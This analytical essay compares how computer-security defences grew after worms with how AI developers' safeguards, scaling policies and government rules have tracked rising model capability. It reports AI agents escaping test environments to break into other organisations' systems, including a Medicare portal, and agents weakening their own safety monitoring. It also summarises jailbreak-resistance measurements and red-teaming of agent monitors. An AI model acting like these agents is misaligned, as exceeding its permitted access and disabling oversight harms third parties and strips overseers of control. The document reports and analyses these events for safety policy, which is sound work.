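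Halstead and Righetti cite figures suggesting that the share of XP users with up-to-date software rose from 5 to 90 per cent. Gkantsidis and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the users they observed had every security patch. But their data leave out computers that never contacted the update service, including those whose owners had turned updates off, so coverage across all Windows machines was lower.

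Infections were also much rarer on the updated systems. Microsoft's free malware-removal tool cleaned 5.7 million computers between January 2005 and March 2006. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports that if every version of Windows had run the tool equally often, XP with Service Pack 2 would have accounted for 3 per cent of the cleaned machines, and the two older versions of XP together for 63 per cent. That implies the older versions needed cleaning about ten times as often on average. Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report on the data, warned that Service Pack 2 was not the only reason. People who install updates may also be less likely to open suspicious attachments.

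These defences arrived slowly. Service Pack 2 came out about three years after Code Red, and many owners kept older software for years afterwards. Route Fifty's *Microsoft* (2002) reported that in late 2002 Microsoft's chief technology officer expected its security programme to produce results only by the end of the decade. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported that the removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day in December 2005.

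### The decline of amateur worms

If the new defences worked, large worms should have become rarer, especially those written by people with modest skills. Halstead and Righetti examined Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of major worms from 1998 to 2023. The table groups its 17 worms by who probably released them.

| Period | Individuals | Organised groups | States | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
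| 2005–2016 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017–2023 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two worms released by states are WannaCry and NotPetya. Five of the eight attributions to individuals are uncertain, but the change is large enough that it would still be there if a few of them were wrong.

The dataset includes a worm if it hit a significant number of companies and a public source claimed that it did more than $800 million of damage. Many of these claims came from news sites, company blogs and consultancies, and nobody can check them. The dataset lists $65 billion of damage for the SoBig worm and $67 billion for MyDoom, figures that Halstead and Righetti consider far too high. They see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time, so they treat the fall in the number of worms as real, though they call the dataset only weak evidence for it.

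Other evidence suggests that worms became harder to write. Halstead and Righetti cite a study that estimates ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million machines in 2000, took one person two weeks to write. They think WannaCry and NotPetya probably took at least a year of work at the skill level found in state agencies.

The firewall and faster patching can explain only part of the decline, because ten of the 13 early worms spread wholly or partly by email. A firewall does little to stop a user from opening an infected attachment. Halstead and Righetti credit email filters for much of the fall in email attacks. Microsoft introduced a filter in 2003 and said the next year that it caught more than 90 per cent of unwanted mail.

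### Criminals who prefer to stay hidden

Worms may also have declined because attackers found better ways to make money. A worm that disrupts airlines attracts the police, while a hidden program that steals passwords or sends spam can earn money for months. Of the computers that Microsoft's tool cleaned, 62 per cent had at least one backdoor that let an attacker control the machine. eWeek's *Microsoft* reported that hidden malware was also common on machines with Service Pack 2. If criminals lost interest in worms, the decline is weak evidence that the defences worked.

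There is good evidence for this explanation among organised criminals. The gang behind Conficker built a network of about ten million machines but never used it for a major attack, apparently because the network had drawn too much attention. North Korea's experience with WannaCry also suggests that worms are a poor way to make money. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack.

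Profit does less to explain why individuals wrote many of the early worms. Some apparently wanted to show off their skill or cause disruption, and people with those motives still exist. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 99 per cent chance that at least one hobbyist would release a data-destroying worm in a given year if hobbyists were able to. They put the chance at 4 per cent for teams of about ten experienced hackers, since such teams are often criminals with more to lose.

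That second estimate is disputed. When Halstead and Righetti surveyed others, the median cybersecurity expert estimated 60 per cent for these teams and the median forecaster 90 per cent. If the forecasters are right, lack of ability also limits organised groups, and the defences deserve more of the credit.

The leak of the American government's attack tools in 2017 is a partial test of whether a lack of skill had been limiting attacks. For a few weeks, anyone could download a working exploit for a flaw that many machines still had. Two major worms soon followed, which suggests that the lack of such exploits had been holding attackers back. But states released both worms. If skill had been the only obstacle for hobbyists, one of them might have released a major worm too, although they may have lacked other skills or been too slow to use the exploit before owners patched their machines.

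The two explanations probably apply to different attackers. Better defences made worms too difficult for most individuals, while organised criminals had more profitable options. Some criminals may have chosen those options because the defences had made worms harder, in which case part of the harm moved elsewhere.

### Security controls in Israeli firms

Studies of individual firms can test more directly whether defences prevent attacks, but their results are hard to interpret because firms often buy protection after an attack, and those most likely to be attacked buy the most. Firms with more protection therefore tend to report more attacks, even if the protection works.

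*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. Each additional security control was associated with an increase of 2.3 percentage points in the chance that a firm had to deal with a cyber incident in the past year.

To separate cause from effect, the study used a government security directive from June 2017 as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a firm's incidents only by changing how many controls it has. Among the 993 firms that knew about the directive, 384 said they had implemented it fully, and the other 609 had implemented it partly or not at all. The directive came out well before the incidents in the survey, so firms that followed it had probably added their controls before those incidents.

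Firms that fully implemented the directive had an average of 15.8 out of 20 controls, and 42 per cent of them had an incident. The other firms had an average of 14.7 controls, and 49 per cent had an incident. If the extra 1.1 controls caused the whole difference, each control cut the chance of an incident by about six percentage points. After adjusting for differences such as size and industry, Gandal and colleagues estimated the effect of each control at 4.7 points.

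They also looked at six basic measures: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption and software that its maker still supports. For the firms most at risk, having all six cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent, but only 37 per cent of the firms had all six.

The estimate is very uncertain. Its p-value is 0.09, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The survey also counted failed attacks that security staff had to handle, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The results therefore measure how often firms had to deal with attacks, not how much damage the attacks did.

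The instrument has a weakness too. Gandal and his co-authors treat full implementation of the directive as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and they assume that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading firms to adopt more controls. But vigilant managers might also train their staff better or check warnings sooner. If so, the method overstates how much the controls reduce incidents. Gandal and his co-authors point to a bias in the other direction, because some firms may have implemented the directive after an attack.

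### Hospitals that spent before a breach

If defences work best when organisations adopt them early, those that wait for harm suffer the first loss and then get less protection from the defences they adopt. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared investments made before a breach with those made in response to one. The data covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

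When the analysis used estimated costs, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a breach rate about 4 per cent lower. Reactive investment had no measurable effect. Taken at face value, these results suggest that societies that defend themselves mainly after suffering harm spend late and achieve less with that spending.

This comparison is less certain than it looks. The estimates are −0.041 and 0.002, with standard errors of 0.017 and 0.018, so if they are independent, the difference between them just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Organisations that have already had a breach may also be easier or more attractive targets, which would make their later spending look ineffective. Kwon and Johnson corrected for some of this selection, but a statistical correction is less reliable than a randomised experiment.

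The reason for investing also seemed to matter. For organisations under legal pressure, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a breach rate only about 1 per cent lower. Temple University's summary suggests that these organisations may focus on satisfying the rules instead of identifying the threats they face. The laws could still be worthwhile, because they were associated with fewer breaches overall in the same analysis.

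A larger study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), covered more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. It found that security investments reduced breaches only in hospitals that built them into their daily work, and even there the benefit took time. Other hospitals seemed to adopt technology mainly for appearances.

However, Angst and colleagues inferred which group each hospital belonged to from its characteristics and from how its risk of a breach changed over time, so the groups partly reflect the outcome the study was trying to explain. *Where is IT in Information Security?* reached a conclusion similar to theirs from eight years of data on 260 listed American firms. It found that investing in security measures might not prevent breaches unless firms also became more aware of the threats.

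The Israeli data are compatible with this view. Among firms with all six basic controls, 47 per cent of those that had fully implemented the directive had an incident, compared with 65 per cent of the others. Gandal's team attributes the gap to some of the other firms probably having bought their controls after an attack. But the same gap would appear if controls worked better in firms that used them carefully. If so, a frightened firm that quickly buys a list of products may get much less protection than would be expected from its budget.

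### Spending and total losses

Total harm can rise even if defences protect the firms that adopt them, because there is more to steal or attackers move to weaker targets. Angst and his co-authors describe security budgets rising fairly steadily in almost every industry over about a decade, during which breaches became more frequent and more severe. Gandal and colleagues likewise write that security investments have grown steadily "with little to show for it".

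These remarks describe a trend but don't measure total losses, which are very hard to add up. Most firms cannot easily estimate what an incident cost them, and published estimates often come from companies that stand to gain from high figures. Disclosure laws also distort long-run counts of breaches.

A rough calculation suggests that yearly damage from worms fell. If each of the 13 worms before 2005 did only the $800 million of damage needed to enter Johansmeyer's dataset, together they would have cost about $10.4 billion, or $1.5 billion a year from 1998 to 2004. The four worms from 2005 to 2023 cost about $660 million a year, using Halstead and Righetti's estimates of $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and $800 million for each of the other two. The fall would be smaller if the early damage claims were exaggerated, and larger if the early worms did much more than the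 minimum.

But the total for the later period depends almost entirely on NotPetya, which, on these assumptions, may have done about as much damage as all 13 early worms combined. Halstead and Righetti think that worse versions of the 2017 worms could plausibly have cost around $100 billion each. One attack of that size would have made the later period far more costly than the earlier one. Defences that stop many small attacks can therefore improve the record for years without removing the most important risk, that of a single very large attack.

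The harm that breaches and unpatched flaws still cause seems to have risen, or at least not fallen. Qualys's customers, for example, fixed far more flaws in 2025 than in 2022 but also left far more unfixed.

Added security spending can work even when losses rise. When the danger quadrupled in the hospital example, doubling the budget cost an extra 10 million dollars a year and saved 80 million, even though losses still more than doubled.

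## How AI safeguards have changed as capabilities grew

Most defenders in the computer-security record acted after an attack, or after someone announced that one was possible. The leading AI developers have tried to decide in advance how to respond. They name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards, and they test new models to see whether any has reached one.

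Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company would add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

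These frameworks come close to promising a response in proportion to the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that AI risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, focuses on harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude".

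When safeguards depend on a threshold, they can stay the same while a model grows more dangerous, then jump when it crosses the threshold. With enough thresholds in the right places, safeguards would still be roughly proportional to the danger. But the developer has to know when a model has reached a threshold, and that has turned out to be hard.

### Precautions against biological weapons

The first large test came in May 2025. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and level 3 (ASL-3) applies once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be well below this threshold but had seen improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. The company therefore began preparing stronger protection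 for its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need it.

The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still could not say whether it had crossed the threshold. The company released the model under ASL-3 anyway, kept investigating, and reserved the right to switch off the new measures if they proved unnecessary.

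The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's replies and block dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, limited how much data could leave its network, and required two people to approve certain sensitive actions. The classifiers used a "moderate" amount of additional computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

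OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. It had announced in June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it was adding safeguards as its models improved. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as having "High" biological capability, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence of this and was taking a precaution. It later took the same precaution with a version of GPT-5.

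The test results were mixed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent answered four out of ten questions correctly on a very hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for the earlier model o3, but did about as well as o3 on some other tests. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an analysis by an outside observer, notes that this was the first time OpenAI had called a system safe because of its safeguards, not just because it lacked dangerous abilities.

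These decisions are better evidence for the optimists than almost anything in the computer-security record. Neither company waited for an attack, or even for proof that its model was dangerous, whereas many of the administrators in Rescorla's study waited for a worm. Protection clearly increased with perceived danger, and it came soon after the danger appeared or even before. But the burden was also fairly light, and Anthropic later described the effect on its operations as reasonable, so we can learn little from the episode about how a developer behaves when safety would mean losing a large part of its business.

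### How long the safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the strength of safeguards more independently. Its experts record how long they take to find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They found one for every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. But for biological misuse, the time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

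Xander Davies of the institute reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Testers needed about five hours to get around safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have evidently put the most work into blocking the requests that could lead to the most deaths, as they would if they matched their effort to the severity of the harm.

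These numbers are not enough to calculate a reliable elasticity. The institute also found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, or growing by about 70 per cent in six months. One safeguard became 40 times as hard to defeat in the same length of time, so protection seems to have far outpaced capability. But a model that scores 70 per cent higher on a test may be much more than 70 per cent more dangerous, or hardly more dangerous at all, and an hour of a tester's time does not measure how much harm a safeguard prevents. The two models are also evidence of a large improvement by particular developers on one kind of misuse, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses how much protection varies between companies and types of misuse.

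Across models, the link between capability and protection is weak. Davies found that differences in capability explained about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes gains in resistance to engineering work rather than to the models' greater intelligence. Safeguards get stronger when a developer chooses to work on them, and a more capable model from a developer that does not may be no harder to misuse than its predecessor.

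Sufficiency is the hardest of the three readings to judge from these data. If an expert charges $200 an hour, raising the time needed for a jailbreak from 10 minutes to seven hours raises its price from about $33 to $1,400, which would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group. But few people have the testers' skill, and finding a jailbreak is only one obstacle. Anthropic's advisers described producing such weapons as long, skilled work that is prone to failure, and an attacker would probably need the model's help many times. The company aims to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, so a technique that took seven hours to find might not last long enough to be useful.

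Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a weak point. Davies found them about 15 times as easy to compromise as closed systems.

Developers have also improved their own testing since then. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own result, and finding more weaknesses makes a model safer only if someone fixes them.

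### What the revisions tightened and loosened

A developer can also change its promises. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows the direction of the changes. The table lists the main ones.

| Date | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research; required reports on capabilities and safeguards | Extended the interval between full tests from three months to six; made the ability to self-replicate a reason for more tests, not automatically for stronger safeguards |
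| March 2025 | Added a threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| May 2025 | – | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | Required public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months | Dropped the unconditional promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards |
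| April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews | – |
| July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public risk report | Guaranteed complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Some of the looser rules may not have made the models less safe. Anthropic found that requiring tests every three months led its staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It excluded insiders because it thought disaster was more likely to come from many people using a jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made ASL-3 easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied it.

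Most of the safeguards added in 2026 have concerned reporting and review, while the largest loosening affected a commitment to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's old policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

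For the most dangerous models, Anthropic's documents recommend more protection than the company is willing to guarantee. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should be able to argue convincingly that even a well-funded team could not misuse or steal it. This would probably take much stronger security than ASL-3, which Anthropic designed to protect against thieves who do not work for a state. If it acts alone, however, the company promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

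Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that it could not clearly tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. When the evidence was unclear, Anthropic applied the safeguards to its own models, but it found that such evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

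This is a problem for the first premise even among specialists who are looking for the danger. They can respond to uncertainty with caution, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, but the measurements that are supposed to inform decisions about a model come after the model does.

The other two reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of putting the highest safeguards in place. In a report, the research organisation RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and says that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

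### Promises under competition

Critics of voluntary safeguards say that companies will withdraw them once they become expensive, and the February rewrite is their best example. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence.

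The argument resembles Kunreuther and Heal's model, in which protecting yourself is worth less when your neighbours do not protect themselves. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay follow the same logic. It promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, which may be the most dangerous case, but says it would strongly consider pausing.

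*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the policy's rewrite, answers that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The author accepts some blame for the impression that the company had bound itself to pause. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the policy had plainly read as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

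That last conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and added new duties. But the timing matters for forecasting how well safeguards will keep pace, because Anthropic gave up the promise before it reached the levels of capability at which keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice. On this evidence, voluntary thresholds can produce more protection while it requires little sacrifice, but are unreliable once a danger calls for sacrifices that rivals are not making.

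Competition can also strengthen safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which developers copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is an executive's account of his own firm's influence, but several developers did copy the 2023 policy, and some later added classifiers similar to Anthropic's. They had good reason to copy such measures, which cost little compared with a pause.

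### Holding back models

Some later decisions required bigger sacrifices. In 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, which was much better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into exploits. On 30 November, it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

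The forgone sales probably cost more than the computing needed to run a classifier. The pause also complicates the critics' case, because it came nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. But the company can reverse it. A developer that pauses general release may still train stronger models or use them in its own research, and some of the worst dangers Anthropic describes would begin inside AI companies.

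The threshold for AI research is meant to detect such a danger. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, largely because AI is doing the research. Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally make AI nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it about 81 times as effective in a year.

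On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met this threshold. It said it based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though the company was uncertain about this.

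A company that declares a danger before its current products display it is doing what the optimists hope for. But Anthropic changed its definition of the danger threshold in April and again in July, and called the threshold difficult to put into practice. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

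The safeguards planned for this stage include complete records of important AI development work, which AI systems then search for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic again recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to show that neither a powerful state nor their own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. The company says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

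Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning goals or habits that their developers did not intend. It rates the company's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such misalignment.

### What developers did after their agents misbehaved

The 2025 precautions were against a harm that nobody had yet suffered. In 2026, developers also had incidents to react to. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

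In the most prominent case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

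Australia's reaction was large compared with the damage, which suggests that officials were responding to what the breach revealed about future dangers. In Schubert's terms, the breach worked as a warning shot. But the delay in telling officials about it added about three months to the response lag, and the crackdown is still only planned, so it does not yet protect anyone.

OpenAI meanwhile extended its monitoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how OpenAI monitored the agents working inside the company. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could escape notice. METR also found that, when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) states that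 the company now monitors every such training run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

As with the patching after Code Red's return, several possible causes came close together. OpenAI had suffered embarrassing incidents, and outsiders had shown it exactly where its monitoring was weak. If the outsiders' findings mattered more, regular outside testing could produce the same improvement without a breach happening first. The wider monitoring did not end the problem. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), describes two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring itself.

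### Washington's response

In February 2026, Anthropic complained that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that the issue had yet to gain much support in the US federal government. It wrote that government engagement was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". Anthropic was lobbying for regulation, so it had reason to emphasize how slow governments had been, but its remark contradicts the expectation that officials will tighten the rules automatically.

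The federal government moved faster over the following months. In May, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI.

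The accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and a separate internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee all three. Mascellino connects the accord's wording about models that hack other systems with incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. In this respect, the government was responding to harm, even if small, that had already occurred.

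The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims for the board committee to have met. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

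All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms similarly. CISA's patching deadlines seem to have helped even though they carried no penalty, but federal agencies had a legal duty to meet them. The accord's signatories can stop complying without breaking any law, and it does not cover developers that never signed.

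Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If capabilities in the fastest-moving areas keep doubling every eight months, they will grow almost fivefold in that time.

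Amodei's outline for legislation also includes evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such rules would answer the objection about competition, because a careful company would no longer fall behind its domestic rivals.

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A developer covered by these laws can't simply abandon its framework, but requiring a published framework is weaker than requiring particular safeguards.

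Governments have responded in the expected direction, and more quickly in 2026 than before. They have mostly asked companies to check and report on their own safeguards. Barnett gave the United States until 2035 to adopt sensible rules, so it is too early to say his forecast has failed.

### Money, staff and computing power

A researcher calculating a response elasticity for AI would need to know how much each developer spends on safety and on capabilities, counted the same way every year. Anthropic's policy makes one officer responsible for allocating "sufficient resources" to the policy, but sets no sum and no share of staff or computing power. Published information about costs is vague, such as the description of the classifiers' burden as "moderate." Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points, but he gives no figures in that essay.

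Even if companies opened their accounts, people could disagree about what counts as safety spending. Classifiers that block questions about weapons clearly do. But training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the guards who protect its weights from terrorists also protect them from competitors. A company that counts all such work can report a much larger safety budget than a critic who counts only work with no commercial use.

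How safety spending compares with capability spending matters as much as its total. If a developer raises its safety budget from $100 million to $200 million while its capability spending rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, it can truthfully say that it has doubled its safety spending, but safety's share of the combined budget has fallen from about 9 per cent to under 5. If danger grows in line with capability spending, the elasticity of safety spending with respect to danger is only 0.5.

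## Whether the computer-security record carries over to AI

An AI company whose safety budget grows more slowly than the danger is in much the same position as a firm that fixes more security flaws every year but still has a growing backlog. But computer security may be a poor guide to AI, because most victims of the recorded attacks recovered and software makers could usually release a fix.

### Harms that come with warnings

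Computer security improved through repeated attacks that did limited damage. Microsoft overhauled its engineering after Code Red and other worms, and within days of Blaster it decided to turn on the Windows firewall. People could see the damage, trace it to a particular flaw and repair most of it before the next attack.

Many AI harms should follow this pattern. Hackers already use AI, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Agents that exceed their instructions leave visible and mostly repairable damage, as OpenAI's did in Australia. The security record is probably a fair guide to harms like these, including how slowly and unevenly societies respond to them.

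A pandemic started with AI's help would be different, because the first successful attack could itself be the disaster. Failed attempts might serve as warnings, but only if somebody noticed them and learned that AI had been involved. An AI system that hid its aims would be even harder to learn from. People could mistake each month without an incident for evidence of safety, as NASA did with the shuttle flights before Challenger.

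Optimists can reply that developers don't always need a disaster before they add safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their protection against biological misuse in 2025 before anyone had suffered an attack from such misuse, and controlled tests can supply some of the warning that a disaster would. But those precautions were fairly cheap, and small incidents may give little idea of how bad a large one could be, since households bought about as much insurance after mild floods as after destructive ones.

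### An argument against postponing failure

If societies learn mainly from harm, preventing small failures could leave them unprepared for large ones. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety* and argue that safety measures could make AI's eventual harm worse. They present this as a puzzle and ask people who work on AI safety to decide which premise to reject.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she gets it, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

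The AI version has four premises:

1. AI will suffer a safety failure, which a footnote defines as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power that we expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

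The argument implies that people should not make AI safer. It does not apply to most everyday precautions. Preventing AI failures gives developers time to build stronger systems, but sterilising surgical instruments does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Failure is not certain in the long run if the yearly chance of it falls fast enough. If the chance is 5 per cent this year and halves every year afterwards, the total chance over all future years is just under 10 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve like this, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while causing damage requires none. They add that even if safety and danger grew equally fast, danger would sometimes exceed safety by chance. These are reasons to expect failures, but they are not based on measurements of how reliable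 AI safeguards can become.

The argument's deeper weakness is that it compares only first failures. If the climber recovers from her low fall and tries again with more skill, she may suffer the high fall as well. The philosophers consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Nobody can stop the last two attacks. Saving the village raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that saving the village is better, but answer that with AI, later disasters are less certain and the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. Their argument then depends on people learning from early failures, as the optimists' argument does.

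Whether a safeguard reduces total harm depends on how much society learns with and without it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of harm, a later one does 10, and a safeguard would prevent the early one. Without the safeguard, society suffers the early failure but has a chance *p* of learning enough from it to prevent the later one, so the expected harm is 1 + 10(1 − *p*). With the safeguard, people gain experience of building defences, which gives them a chance *s* of preventing the later failure, so the expected harm is 10(1 − *s*). Leaving out the safeguard is better only if *p* exceeds *s* by more than 10 percentage points. If the later failure were 1,000 times as bad as the early one, any difference above 0.1 percentage points would be enough. The argument against early safeguards is therefore more troubling the worse the later failure would be.

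The evidence is mixed on whether people learn more from failing or from building defences. California's voters paid for flood control only after Hurricane Katrina, which suggests that they learn more from failure. But some machines were still unpatched when NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry, and hospitals seemed to gain more from security spending before a breach than after one, though the evidence for that difference is weak. A mild failure may also teach people too little. The philosophers consider whether only a severe failure would persuade people to stop for good. They call this hope somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

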